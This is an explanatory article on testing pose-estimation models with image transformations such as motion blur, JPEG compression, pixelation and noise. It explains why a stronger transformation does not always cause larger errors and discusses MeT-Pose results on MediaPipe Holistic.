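# Blur, compression and other image changes as tests for pose-estimation models, and why their effects are hard to predict

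## What pose models do and how they are tested without labelled answers

Pose estimation means finding the position of a body, a hand or an object in an image. A pose model takes a photograph or video frame and returns the coordinates of a fixed list of named points, called keypoints, such as the left wrist or the right knee. Camera shake, compression and poor light can degrade images, so people who depend on these models test them by deliberately blurring, compressing, shrinking or recolouring an image and checking whether the keypoints stay where they should. Each controlled change is called a test transformation, and the original is called the clean image.

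*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (Duran, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) represents a model's output as a list of sets of keypoints, one set for each subject in the image. The list is empty if the model finds nobody. Every keypoint has a name and coordinates, and many models add a confidence value. The number of keypoints depends on the model. COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, uses 17 for the body, and *Whole-Body Human Pose Estimation in the Wild* (2020) extended that set to 133 by adding the face, hands and feet. MediaPipe Holistic, an open-source system from Google, returns 33 keypoints for the body, 21 for each hand and 468 for the face. Keypoints can also describe the pose of objects, which have no joints. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) describes methods that predict a handful of points, such as the eight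 corners of an imaginary box around the object, and use them to compute the object's position and orientation.

Sign language researchers are among the main users of pose models. Many translation systems work from keypoints instead of raw video, because keypoints contain far less data and partly hide who is signing. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (O'Brien, Sant and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pose models by feeding their output into otherwise identical translation systems. The two best models led to scores of about 11.5 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, compared with about 10 for MediaPipe Holistic. Models that often left out hand keypoints tended to give worse translations.

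In sport, a pose model's output can affect whether a goal counts. The 16 tracking cameras in each World Cup stadium produce over 150 million data points per match, according to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026). The same article says the offside system alerts the officials on the pitch directly when a player is clearly offside. The cameras follow dozens of points on every player several times a second, according to beIN Sports' *FIFA will use new technology to improve officiating at the World Cup* (2026).

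Doctors need finer measurements. *Markerless gait analysis for children and adolescents with juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Behl, Papies and colleagues, 2026) filmed 108 young people walking past a single camera and computed their hip, knee and ankle angles from keypoints. Patients with active arthritis moved the knee through 46.3 degrees on average and healthy children through 49.8, a difference of 3.5 degrees. On a lower leg 35 centimetres long, placing the ankle keypoint 2 centimetres to one side changes the measured knee angle by about 3 degrees, which is nearly as much.

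Roboticists use keypoints to turn videos of people into instructions for robots. The method in *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) extracts 21 hand keypoints at each time step of a video and converts them into positions for a robot's arm and finger joints. A survey of such work, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), warns that good accuracy within the camera's view is not enough if the hand's path drifts over time or its relation to the object is wrong.

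In each of these fields, a further computation uses the keypoints, so errors in the keypoints affect its results. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Monocular and Multi-view 3D Human Pose Estimation Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a simple network that converts two-dimensional keypoints into a three-dimensional pose made much smaller errors with the true keypoints than with those from a detector.

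### Top-down and bottom-up systems

Pose systems handle images with several people in one of two ways. A top-down system first finds each person and then looks for that person's joints. A bottom-up system first finds all the joints in the image and then groups them by person.

Behl and colleagues' system is a simple example of the top-down approach. One network draws a box around the child, the software crops the frame to that box, and a second network finds the keypoints inside it. The software keeps 12 of them and computes the joint angles. Each model or processing step that passes its output on to another is called a stage, and the part of the image that one stage crops for a later one is called a region of interest.

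OpenPose is the best-known bottom-up system. It predicts the joints and a field of small arrows that run along the limbs. If the arrows lead from an elbow to a wrist, the two belong to the same person.

*PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes top-down systems as more accurate and bottom-up systems as better suited to crowds, provided they group keypoints into people correctly. The computation a top-down system needs grows in proportion to the number of people, because the second network has to run once per person (*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, 2026). Some newer models, such as YOLO-Pose, predict people and keypoints in a single pass.

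The plan also determines how a system can go wrong. If blur shifts the box in a top-down system, the second network receives the wrong part of the image and may miss a wrist it would otherwise have found. A bottom-up system doesn't use a box, but it can locate every joint correctly and still attach one person's wrist to another person's elbow.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. The paper uses "ground truth" for an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one.

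In pose estimation, anyone can point to a wrist in a picture, but for nearly all images nobody has marked where it is, because labelling is slow. *Whole-Body Human Pose Estimation in the Wild* reports that a professional takes up to 10 minutes to label a face and a minute and a half to label a hand. Correcting a model's guesses is quicker than starting from nothing. In *IMPose*, Geo, Mao and colleagues (2026) timed eight experienced annotators making such corrections and measured about 14 seconds per person per frame, or 3 to 4 seconds with a new tool that carries each correction forward to later frames.

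Duran and colleagues ran some of their tests on 55,775 frames of signed German weather forecasts. Correcting the body keypoints at 14 seconds per frame would take about 217 hours. Labelling both hands from scratch, at up to a minute and a half per hand, would take up to about 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This helps explain why labelled checks are often small. Behl and colleagues, for example, had an expert label 379 frames from two walking sequences.

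Labelled test data is also rarely reusable across projects. Duran and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in what applications need to track, such as fingertips, hips or the legs of a cow. The labels themselves are uncertain, because human annotators do not put their marks in exactly the same place. *Whole-Body Human Pose Estimation in the Wild* found more scatter for body keypoints than for those of the face and hands.

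### Metamorphic testing

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without an oracle, which is a means of checking whether an output is correct. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, where checking that a route is the shortest may be impractical. If every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can therefore run the program both ways and, without knowing the true distance, conclude that it has a fault if the two results differ.

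A metamorphic relation, also called a metamorphic rule, pairs a relation between two inputs with a relation that must then hold between their outputs. In the notation of *Gimitest* (2026), if r₁(x, y) holds for inputs x and y, then r₂(P(x), P(y)) must hold for the program P. Because the check needs no human answer, a tester can produce very large numbers of test cases, an advantage that *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) list Adobe, Google and Meta among the companies reported to have used metamorphic testing.

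For a pose model, the simplest example is a mirror. Measure horizontal position from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right edge, and suppose that the model places a wrist at 0.30. The tester flips the image from left to right and runs the model again. The same wrist should now be at 0.70, at the same height as before. (A left hand in a mirror looks like a right hand, so the tester also has to swap the names "left" and "right" before comparing.)

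Suppose the model returns 0.72. A difference that small would matter in few applications, so the tester needs a threshold. Duran and colleagues measure errors on the body in shoulder widths, so that errors are comparable between people near the camera and people far away. If the shoulders are 0.20 apart, the wrist is off by 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1 shoulder widths. The model passes if the threshold is 0.2 but violates the rule if it is 0.05. Duran and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, since a fitness app can tolerate errors that would ruin a sign in sign language.

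The rule for blur, compression and colour changes is even simpler: the keypoints should not move. But this rule is a useful test only if the transformation is not too strong. Strength, which benchmarks often call severity, is the setting for how large the change is, such as the length of a blur or the level of compression. If an image were so blurred that nobody could find the wrist, a violation would reveal little about the model. Duran and colleagues found that some of their rules and settings did not suit the images and artificially raised the error rates, so they also reported results for a restricted set.

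A test against labels instead measures how far the model's keypoints lie from marks made by a person, usually as an average distance or as the share of keypoints within a fixed distance of the mark. Fernandez, Abdiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *From pose estimation accuracy to motor biomarker reliability*, distinguished this accuracy from stability under disturbance, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ more widely in stability. A metamorphic test measures only agreement between two outputs, so it misses any mistake that the model makes both times. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* reports that models trained only on images of able-bodied people sometimes predict a limb that is missing. A model that predicts the same missing forearm in the clean image and in its mirror image passes the mirror test. When a model violates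 a rule, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the test does not show which.

Duran and colleagues compared the two methods on 835 film frames for which labels existed. Some frames failed both tests, and each method also caught failures that the other missed. Metamorphic testing with many rules found more failures, except at low thresholds, where nearly every frame failed under either method. The higher count may partly reflect the number of checks, because a frame had one chance to fail the labelled test but up to 122 chances to fail the metamorphic one, where violating a single rule was enough.

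The methods can also be combined. Blurring a picture does not move the subject's wrist, so a label made for the clean image still holds for the blurred one. Benchmarks such as PoseBench rely on this when they report a model's average accuracy across five strengths of an image change.

### Monotonic and non-monotonic effects

Testing the intuitive idea that more blur does more harm requires an exact definition of "more harm", and there are at least two reasonable ones.

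For a given image and kind of transformation, let e(s) be the model's error at strength s. The effect on that image is monotonic if the error never falls as the strength grows, meaning e(s) ≤ e(t) whenever s < t. It is non-monotonic if some weaker change causes a larger error than a stronger one, meaning e(s) > e(t) for at least one pair s < t.

E(s) is the average error over many images at strength s. The effect is monotonic on average if it meets the same definition with E in place of e. An effect that is monotonic on every image is also monotonic on average, but the reverse does not follow, as three invented images can show.

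| Image | Error under weak blur | Error under strong blur |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The average error doubles from weak to strong blur, as expected, and the number of failures at a threshold of 0.2 rises from one to two. But image B fails under weak blur and passes under strong blur, so a tester who ran only the strong blur would find the failures on A and C and miss the one on B.

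The failure set for a given strength is the set of images that fail at that strength. In the table, the failure sets are {B} for weak blur and {A, C} for strong blur, which share no images. Failure sets are nested if every image that fails at one strength also fails at every greater strength. If the effect is monotonic on every image, the failure sets are nested at any threshold. At a particular threshold, they can be nested even if some errors decrease slightly as strength increases, say from 0.12 to 0.08, because neither value counts as a failure.

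Testers can assume that a pose model that passes on a strongly blurred image will also pass on a weakly blurred version if and only if the failure sets are nested, meaning that every image that fails under weak blur also fails under strong blur. An average failure rate that rises with blur strength cannot establish this. If the failure sets are nested, the tester can run the strongest setting alone and treat the weaker ones as covered. Otherwise, each weaker setting needs its own run, and a pass at one strength is evidence about that strength only. Duran and colleagues found no clear order among blur settings in their tests of MediaPipe Holistic, although they remark that one might expect it.

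## How blur, compression and other test transformations are computed

The strength of a blur is set by a number, such as a length of 5 or 11, but the blurred images are harder to rank than the numbers. A longer blur can leave visible a pattern that a shorter one would erase, and coarser compression can preserve a detail that finer compression alters. Some of the irregularity in test results may therefore come from the images rather than the pose model.

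### Families of transformations

Duran and colleagues group their transformations into changes in shape or orientation, changes in image quality and changes in colour. Testers also use a fourth kind of transformation, which covers parts of the image.

| Family | Examples | What the keypoints should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Mirroring, rotation, stretching | Move by a known amount |
| Image quality | Motion blur, compression, pixelation, noise, darkening | Stay where they are |
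| Colour | Greyscale, shifted hues, fewer colours | Stay where they are |
| Masking | Black patches, a repainted background | Stay where they are, if enough of the body remains visible |

Spatial changes need some geometry before the tester can compare two outputs. Rotating an image anticlockwise by an angle ω moves a keypoint that lies x pixels to the right of the centre and y pixels above it to

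(x cos ω − y sin ω, x sin ω + y cos ω).

Rotating an image by 10 degrees moves a wrist from 100 pixels right of the centre to 98.5 pixels right and 17.4 pixels up. The tester applies the same rotation to the keypoints from the clean image and compares the result with the model's output for the rotated image. Duran and colleagues rotated images by 5 to 25 degrees and stretched them to between 0.6 and 1.4 times their original width or height. They also ran the model twice on unchanged images to check that it gave the same output.

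Masks differ mainly in which part of the image they cover. *Robustness Evaluation in Hand Pose Estimation Models using Metamorphic Testing* (Pu, Chong and Lim, 2023) puts black circles with a radius of 10 pixels over the keypoints of a hand, from one circle at the first level to 21 at the last. Each level hides everything the previous level hid, which is true of few other transformations. Duran and colleagues can also limit a change to the skin, hair, clothes or background. In one setting, they paint the whole background a colour close to skin.

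Many more transformations exist than pose testers can use. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, reviewed 56 papers and found 50 techniques, including some that paste a piece of one photograph into another and some that generate new images. They tested systems that search for similar pictures, so a valid transformation only had to preserve the category of the image, such as "dog". A pose test also needs the correct positions of body parts. An elastic distortion may leave a dog recognisable but move its paw several pixels, and the tester would then have to work out the paw's new position.

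### Motion blur

When a camera or a hand moves during an exposure, light from one point in the scene falls on several pixels. A program imitates this by replacing each pixel with an average of the pixels along a short line through it. The general operation is a convolution, which uses a small grid of weights called a kernel. If I is the clean image and k the kernel, the blurred image B is

B(x, y) = Σ k(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j),

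where the sum runs over all cells (i, j) of the kernel and (0, 0) is its centre. (Strictly, convolution also flips the kernel, but a symmetric kernel looks the same either way.) For the simplest motion blur of length L, the kernel contains 1/L in each of the L cells along a line and 0 everywhere else. Pu and colleagues describe a kernel of ones and zeros, which has the same effect once the program divides the sum by the number of ones. Without that division the image would become far too bright.

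A horizontal motion blur of length 5 turns a sharp vertical edge between a black area (brightness 0) and a grey area (brightness 100) into a ramp, with brightness values of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A longer blur makes a longer ramp, while a vertical blur leaves the edge unchanged. The effect of a motion blur therefore depends on its length, its direction and the direction of the edges in the picture.

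Blur length is usually given in pixels, so its meaning depends on the size of the image. Pu and colleagues used a kernel of 20 by 20 pixels on images 244 pixels wide, about 8% of the width. On a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the same kernel would cover about 1%. The length also depends on how a program counts pixels along a diagonal. In a 20-by-20 kernel, a horizontal line of 20 cells extends 19 pixels from the first centre to the last, while a diagonal line of 20 cells extends about 27. Horizontal and diagonal blurs with the same kernel size therefore differ in length as well as direction.

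The rule that keypoints should not move also depends on the blur extending equally far in both directions. In Albumentations, a software library for altering images, a setting from −1 to 1 controls this balance. At either extreme the blur extends to one side only, and a one-sided blur of length 11 shifts the centre of every smeared point by 5 pixels. By default the library picks a value in this range at random and may also move the kernel off centre. This does little harm when adding variety to training images, but in a pose test it changes the correct keypoint positions.

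#### How a longer blur can restore a pattern

Four fingers held side by side in a hand about 20 pixels wide look roughly like light and dark vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Suppose the brightness of these stripes follows a smooth wave with an average of 128, rising 100 levels above that in the middle of each light stripe.

A horizontal blur of length 5 always averages over exactly one full repeat of the stripes, so light and dark cancel, every pixel becomes 128, and the stripes disappear. A blur of length 7 brings them back with light and dark exchanged, at about 23% of their original contrast. When the kernel is centred on a light stripe, the middle five pixels still average 128, but the two extra pixels, one at each end, lie in dark stripes and pull the average down to 105. When it is centred on a dark stripe, the extra pixels pull the average up.

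Engineers know this behaviour from sound and radio signals. *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing* gives the formula for a moving average, which is the same computation in one dimension. For a pattern with frequency f, meaning the number of repeats per pixel, an average over L pixels multiplies the contrast by

c(L) = sin(πLf) / (L sin πf).

A negative value means that light and dark have changed places. For f = 1/5 the formula gives:

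| Blur length | Contrast left | Brightness in the middle of a formerly light stripe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no blur) | 100% | 228 |
| 3 | 54% | 182 |
| 5 | 0% | 128 |
| 7 | 23%, inverted | 105 |
| 9 | 11%, inverted | 117 |
| 11 | 9% | 137 |

Duran and colleagues used lengths of 5, 7, 9 and 11, so a pattern like this would disappear at their weakest setting, return inverted at the next two and appear the right way round at the strongest. A model that looks for fingertips might do worse with inverted stripes than with none, because the gaps would look like fingers.

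A pattern steadily loses contrast as the blur grows, as long as the pattern repeats over a distance greater than the blur length. For example, a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels loses about 2% of its contrast at length 5 and 12% at length 11. A real photograph mixes patterns of all sizes, and on the whole a longer blur removes more detail. Only fine patterns can gain contrast as the blur grows, and these are the patterns that matter for hands in a wide shot.

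Another common kernel gives pixels near the centre more weight than those at the ends. The weight at distance j from the centre is proportional to exp(−j²/2σ²), a bell curve whose width depends on σ. A second setting, the radius, determines where the program cuts off the curve. PHP's manual for the motion blur in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, recommends a radius larger than σ. If the weights have faded almost to nothing by the cut-off, fine stripes disappear and do not reappear. With a radius of 10 and a σ of 3, the outermost weight is 0.4% of the central one. With a radius of 20 and a σ of 15, it is still 41%, so the kernel ends abruptly and some of the rebound returns.

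#### How a pixel grid bends a direction

A kernel is a tiny image, and a small grid can represent only a few directions. Suppose a program draws a line at 40 degrees by starting in the centre and filling the cell nearest to the line in each column. The line rises by 0.84 cells after one column, which rounds to 1, and by 1.68 after two, which rounds to 2. A 5-by-5 kernel has only two columns on each side of the centre, so the result is exactly the 45-degree diagonal.

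An 11-by-11 kernel has five columns on each side of the center, and the line's exact heights in them are 0.84, 1.68, 2.52, 3.36 and 4.20. These round to 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, whereas a true diagonal would have heights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rounded line now differs from the diagonal and rises at about 39 degrees from end to end.

With the direction set to 40 degrees, a 7-by-7 kernel still contains the plain 45-degree diagonal, but the line in a 9-by-9 kernel runs at about 37 degrees. Raising the length from 7 to 9 therefore also turns the blur by about 8 degrees. Similarly, a setting of 100 degrees produces a vertical line in a 5-by-5 kernel and a slightly tilted one in larger kernels. Duran and colleagues included both directions, along with 0 and 70 degrees.

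Some programs reduce the problem by sharing weight between neighbouring cells. Kornia, another image-processing library, rotates a horizontal kernel to the requested angle, and the user can choose either nearest-cell rounding or bilinear interpolation, which splits each weight among the surrounding cells. Interpolation keeps the line closer to the requested angle but thickens it slightly, so it also blurs the image a little sideways. Two programs given the same length and angle can therefore produce different images. Neither will exactly match the blur from a shaking camera, which rarely moves in a straight line at constant speed.

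### JPEG compression

A JPEG file takes up little space because the format stores fine detail only roughly. The program separates brightness from colour, usually keeps the colour at reduced resolution, and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a uniform area to a fine checkerboard. A formula known as the discrete cosine transform gives the amount of each pattern:

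F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16].

Here f(x, y) is the brightness minus 128, and both sums run from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The numbers u and v, also from 0 to 7, set how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block. Each F(u, v) is a coefficient, and F(0, 0) is eight times the average of f over the block.

Reducing the colour resolution discards some colour detail for good. The transform itself loses nothing apart from tiny rounding errors, because a reverse formula recovers the values that went into each block. The main loss comes next. The program divides each coefficient by a step size q, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies by q again:

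F′ = q · round(F/q).

Stronger compression uses a larger step, but this doesn't always increase the error in a given coefficient. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 14 is divided by 10, rounded to 1 and restored as 10, an error of 4. With a step of 14, it is restored exactly. With a step of 30, 14/30 rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears from the block and the error is 14. The largest possible error is half the step, so it rises steadily from 5 to 7 to 15.

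Many test photographs are already JPEG files, so their coefficients have been rounded once before the test. If a camera saved a picture with a step of 14 for some pattern, the coefficients for that pattern are all close to multiples of 14, and compressing the picture again with the same step hardly changes them. A smaller step of 10 would normally change them less, but here it moves 14 to 10 and 28 to 30. The average error over a whole image still tends to rise with the step size, but it is a poor guide to the error in the few blocks that may hold the detail a model uses to place a wrist.

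Users normally choose a quality setting instead of a step size. In libjpeg, the most common JPEG software, the steps are twice as large at quality 25 as at quality 50, and about seven times as large at quality 7. At quality 7 the step for F(0, 0) is 114, so the average brightness of a block can take only values about 14 levels apart. If a forearm is 10 levels brighter than the wall behind it, blocks on the arm and wall may come out equal, which makes the arm fade into the wall, or 14 levels apart, which makes it stand out more than before.

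### Pixelation, colour, brightness and noise

To pixelate an image, a program shrinks it and enlarges it again without smoothing. If the size shrinks by a whole number b, every block of b by b pixels takes on a single colour, often the block's average:

P(x, y) = (1/b²) · (sum of I over the block that contains (x, y)).

Ma and colleagues shrink images to between 60% and 25% of their width and height. At 25%, one value replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels, and at 50% the blocks are 2 by 2. The grid is most uneven at 60%, the weakest setting, because three small pixels have to fill the space of five, so some come out two pixels wide and others one. Duran and colleagues reduce the resolution by factors from 0.98 down to 0.1. Most pose models also resize their input, which adds further rounding.

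Colour quantisation means keeping fewer distinct colours. Each colour channel normally has 8 bits, or 256 levels. If a program keeps n bits and drops the rest, a value v becomes

2^(8−n) · floor(v / 2^(8−n)),

where "floor" means rounding down. Ma and colleagues keep 5, 4, 3, 2 and finally 1 bit. Imagine an arm with the value 200 in front of a wall with the value 180:

| Bits kept | Arm | Wall | Difference |
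|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (clean) | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 176 | 24 |
| 4 | 192 | 176 | 16 |
| 3 | 192 | 160 | 32 |
| 2 | 192 | 128 | 64 |
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

With 2 bits, the arm stands out three times as clearly as in the clean image, and with 1 bit it is invisible. Slightly different values would produce a different pattern, because the result depends on which side of a rounding boundary each value falls.

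Gamma correction changes brightness unevenly. Pu and colleagues scale each pixel to a value between 0 and 1, raise it to a power γ and scale it back:

I′ = 255 · (I/255)^γ.

A γ above 1 darkens the image and a γ below 1 lightens it, changing the greys but not black or white. A γ of 1 changes nothing, and the effect grows in either direction from there, so a tester has to treat darkening and lightening as separate series. Ma and colleagues also call their darkness setting gamma, but describe it as a factor that scales the pixel values down. With γ = 0.5, a mid-grey of 128 becomes 181 under the power formula and 64 under theirs.

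Other settings have no natural order. Shifting hues around a colour wheel by 360 degrees returns the original image. Duran and colleagues' brightness rule replaces each value v with a + m·v, so with a = 20 and m = 0.8, values below 100 rise and values above 100 fall. They also use a bilateral filter, which smooths textures but preserves edges, with seven strengths and four sizes. A high strength with a small size is not clearly weaker or stronger than a low strength with a large size.

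Gaussian noise adds to each pixel a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Impulse noise replaces a given percentage of pixels with black or white ones. If the program draws new random numbers at every strength, weak noise may happen to hit the wrist while strong noise misses it, so the error could fall by chance as the noise increases. Reusing the same random numbers avoids this. For impulse noise, the program gives each pixel one fixed random number from 0 to 100 and replaces the pixels whose numbers are below the chosen percentage, so strong noise replaces every pixel that weak noise does.

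### Where the five levels come from

Many benchmarks, including PoseBench, grade the severity of their image changes from 1 to 5. The scale goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). That paper applied 15 types of damage, at five levels each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 damaged versions of every image and tests whether a model can still identify what a photograph shows. A preliminary version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), used the same types and levels.

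Hendrycks and Dietterich give a simple reason for having levels: in practice, damage varies in intensity. They wanted a range from "negligible to pulverizing". Their description of the design sets out this aim but no rule for spacing the levels. The values are lists of numbers in the code, one list for each type. YAMLE, an open-source library that adapts this code, contains the following ones for images larger than 64 pixels:

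| Type of change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur (radius, σ) | 10, 3 | 15, 5 | 15, 8 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
| Impulse noise (% of pixels) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 27 |
| Pixelation (% of size kept) | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| JPEG quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Colour saturation (multiplied by) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

The levels are not evenly spaced, and those for colour saturation change direction. Levels 1 and 2 reduce the colour in the image, while levels 3 to 5 exaggerate it. Saturation is one of four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for trial runs, but elastic distortion, one of the main 15, also changes irregularly between levels. Its code combines a random skew of the whole image with local warping, and the limit on the skew is ten times larger at level 2 than at level 3.

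The motion blur code picks a new random direction, between −45 and 45 degrees, each time it is applied, so the level 3 version of an image may be blurred in a different direction from the level 2 version. This hardly affects an average over thousands of images, which is what ImageNet-C was for, but it matters when following a single image from level to level.

Nor does a level mean the same for different types of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To make scores comparable, they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

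CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

ResNet-50, a later classifier, scores 0.57 for brightness and 0.77 for JPEG compression, so it made 57% and 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some types of change being harder than others. Adding the errors across severity levels hides how they vary from level to level, so a model that does worse at level 2 than at level 3 can have the same score as one whose errors rise steadily.

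Later users have had to decide which levels are fair. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust the internal representations of image models, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. In its tests of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from level 3 onwards. Shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light, did so from level 4. De Silva and colleagues tested each technique at only one strength and warn that milder or stronger settings might change their results.

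PoseBench, by Ma and colleagues, takes its settings for motion blur, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast unchanged from the ImageNet-C code. Its settings for Gaussian noise are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, whereas those in the ImageNet-C code run from 0.08 to 0.38 of the full brightness range. The ImageNet-C code uses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 as the widths of its Gaussian blur in pixels. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, noise with a standard deviation of 6 would be barely noticeable, so it is unclear how much noise PoseBench adds.

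The effect of the inherited values also depends on scale. The ImageNet-C code has separate lists for small images. At level 5, the JPEG quality is 7 for large images but 40 for those of 32 pixels or less. The 2018 version of the benchmark reports that, even with such adjustments, results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. In pose estimation, the size of the person in the image matters too. At levels 2 to 4, the motion-blur kernel is 31 pixels long. This is about twice the length of the forearm of someone 100 pixels tall, which measures about 15 pixels. For someone 600 pixels tall in the same photograph, the kernel covers about a third of the forearm.

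## Motion-blur tests on MediaPipe Holistic

Duran and colleagues tested MediaPipe Holistic with their framework MeT-Pose, which they presented at the software-testing conference ICST in 2025. They found no clear order among the blur settings. In their published figures, however, 84% to 97% of the failures on film frames under a weaker blur recur under a stronger blur in the same direction. A test at the highest strength alone would therefore catch most of the failures that weaker blurs cause.

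### Images and settings

MeT-Pose checks every metamorphic rule on every image and needs no access to the model's inner workings.

Of the 122 settings in the full list, 15 are motion blurs. They combine each of the lengths 5, 7 and 9 with directions of 0, 40, 70 and 100 degrees, and length 11 with all of these directions except 40 degrees. The restricted list, which omits unsuitable settings, has 19 settings, of which only two are blurs, both of length 11.

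The 835 film frames come from FLIC, a collection that shows one or more people in all kinds of settings. Crowd workers marked 11 keypoints in each frame. The 55,775 frames of signed weather forecasts come from PHOENIX, a collection in which the signers wear black and stand in front of a plain background, at about the same distance from the camera. PHOENIX has written translations but no keypoint labels.

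The model ran in its static-image mode, which handles each frame separately. Two runs on the same image always gave the same keypoints, so random variation between runs cannot explain any of the results.

### The error score

MeT-Pose measures body errors in shoulder widths. For the face it uses the distance between the irises instead, and for a hand the distance from the wrist to the first joint of the middle finger. The error for the image is the median over all keypoints:

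error = median of (distance between expected and actual position / body measurement).

The median error can stay low even when almost half of the keypoints are badly misplaced. If 16 of Holistic's 33 body keypoints were placed anywhere in the picture, the median would still be no higher than the largest error among the other 17. Duran and colleagues chose the median because it tolerates such errors, and many applications can cope with one badly placed keypoint. For sign language, the median can hide a serious failure, because a frame may pass the body test with both wrists in the wrong place.

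If the model finds a person in only one of the two images, the error is infinite and exceeds every threshold. If it finds nobody in either, the error is 0. The formula for the infinite case uses ⊻ ("exactly one of the two"), which is easy to misread as ∨ ("at least one of the two"). Under that misreading, the zero-error rule could never apply. The results confirm the ⊻ reading, since the model found nobody in either the clean or the mirrored version of 16 film frames, and those frames passed the mirror test.

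Every frame in FLIC shows a person, so an empty output is always a mistake there. Only two film frames passed the full list at the strictest threshold, and the model found nobody in any version of either.

### Violations under different rules and thresholds

Duran and colleagues had no particular application in mind, so they tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and infinity. The table gives the percentage of frames that violated at least one rule, judged by the body keypoints.

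| Rules | Frames | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 1 | Infinite errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | Film | 99.8 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 83.5 |
| Full list | Sign language | 100 | 100 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| Restricted list | Film | 99.4 | 99.4 | 61.4 | 42.9 |
| Restricted list | Sign language | 99.98 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 9.6 |
| Greyscale and mirror | Film | 80.0 | 43.1 | 40.1 | 27.2 |
| Greyscale and mirror | Sign language | 10.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

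A single setting can account for most of the violations. At a threshold of 0.2, the restricted list's 36.7% on sign-language frames comes almost entirely from squeezing the picture to 60% of its width. On film frames, rotating the picture by 10 degrees produced a violation in about 98% of cases, but the same rotation produced none in the 55,775 sign-language frames. A slight tilt should not make a pose model fail on nearly every film frame, so the check itself may be partly at fault. A program that rotates coordinates given as fractions of width and height, without correcting for the frame's aspect ratio, would misplace the expected keypoints most in wide pictures.

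Removing the colour had a surprisingly large effect on film frames. In 23.8% of them, the model found a person in the clean image but nobody in the greyscale copy. On sign-language frames, the same change hardly ever moved the body keypoints but moved the hand keypoints more often. At a threshold of 0.2, greyscale caused violations for the left hand in 17.4% of frames and for the right hand in 20.2%. In more than half of these cases, the model found the hand in only one of the two versions.

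### Comparison with labelled testing

At a threshold of 0.2, 23.4% of the film frames failed the test against the crowd workers' labels. The next table shows how these failures overlap with the metamorphic ones, as percentages of the 835 frames.

| Metamorphic rules | Failed both tests | Failed the labelled test only | Failed the metamorphic test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 10.8 | 12.6 | 4.7 |
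| Greyscale | 13.8 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Restricted list | 22.8 | 0.6 | 76.6 |
| Full list | 23.1 | 0.2 | 76.6 |

The labelled check is a single check, so it is fairest to compare it with one rule at a time. It found more failures than mirroring (15.5% of frames) but fewer than greyscale (38.5%). The restricted list found failures in nearly every frame, in large part because it includes the doubtful rotation rule.

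Duran and colleagues also conclude that MeT-Pose finds larger errors, because its lead persists at high thresholds. But many of the violations at those thresholds come from infinite errors, including about two thirds of the greyscale failures at a threshold of 0.2. The conclusion therefore largely reflects how often the model stops detecting a person when the image changes.

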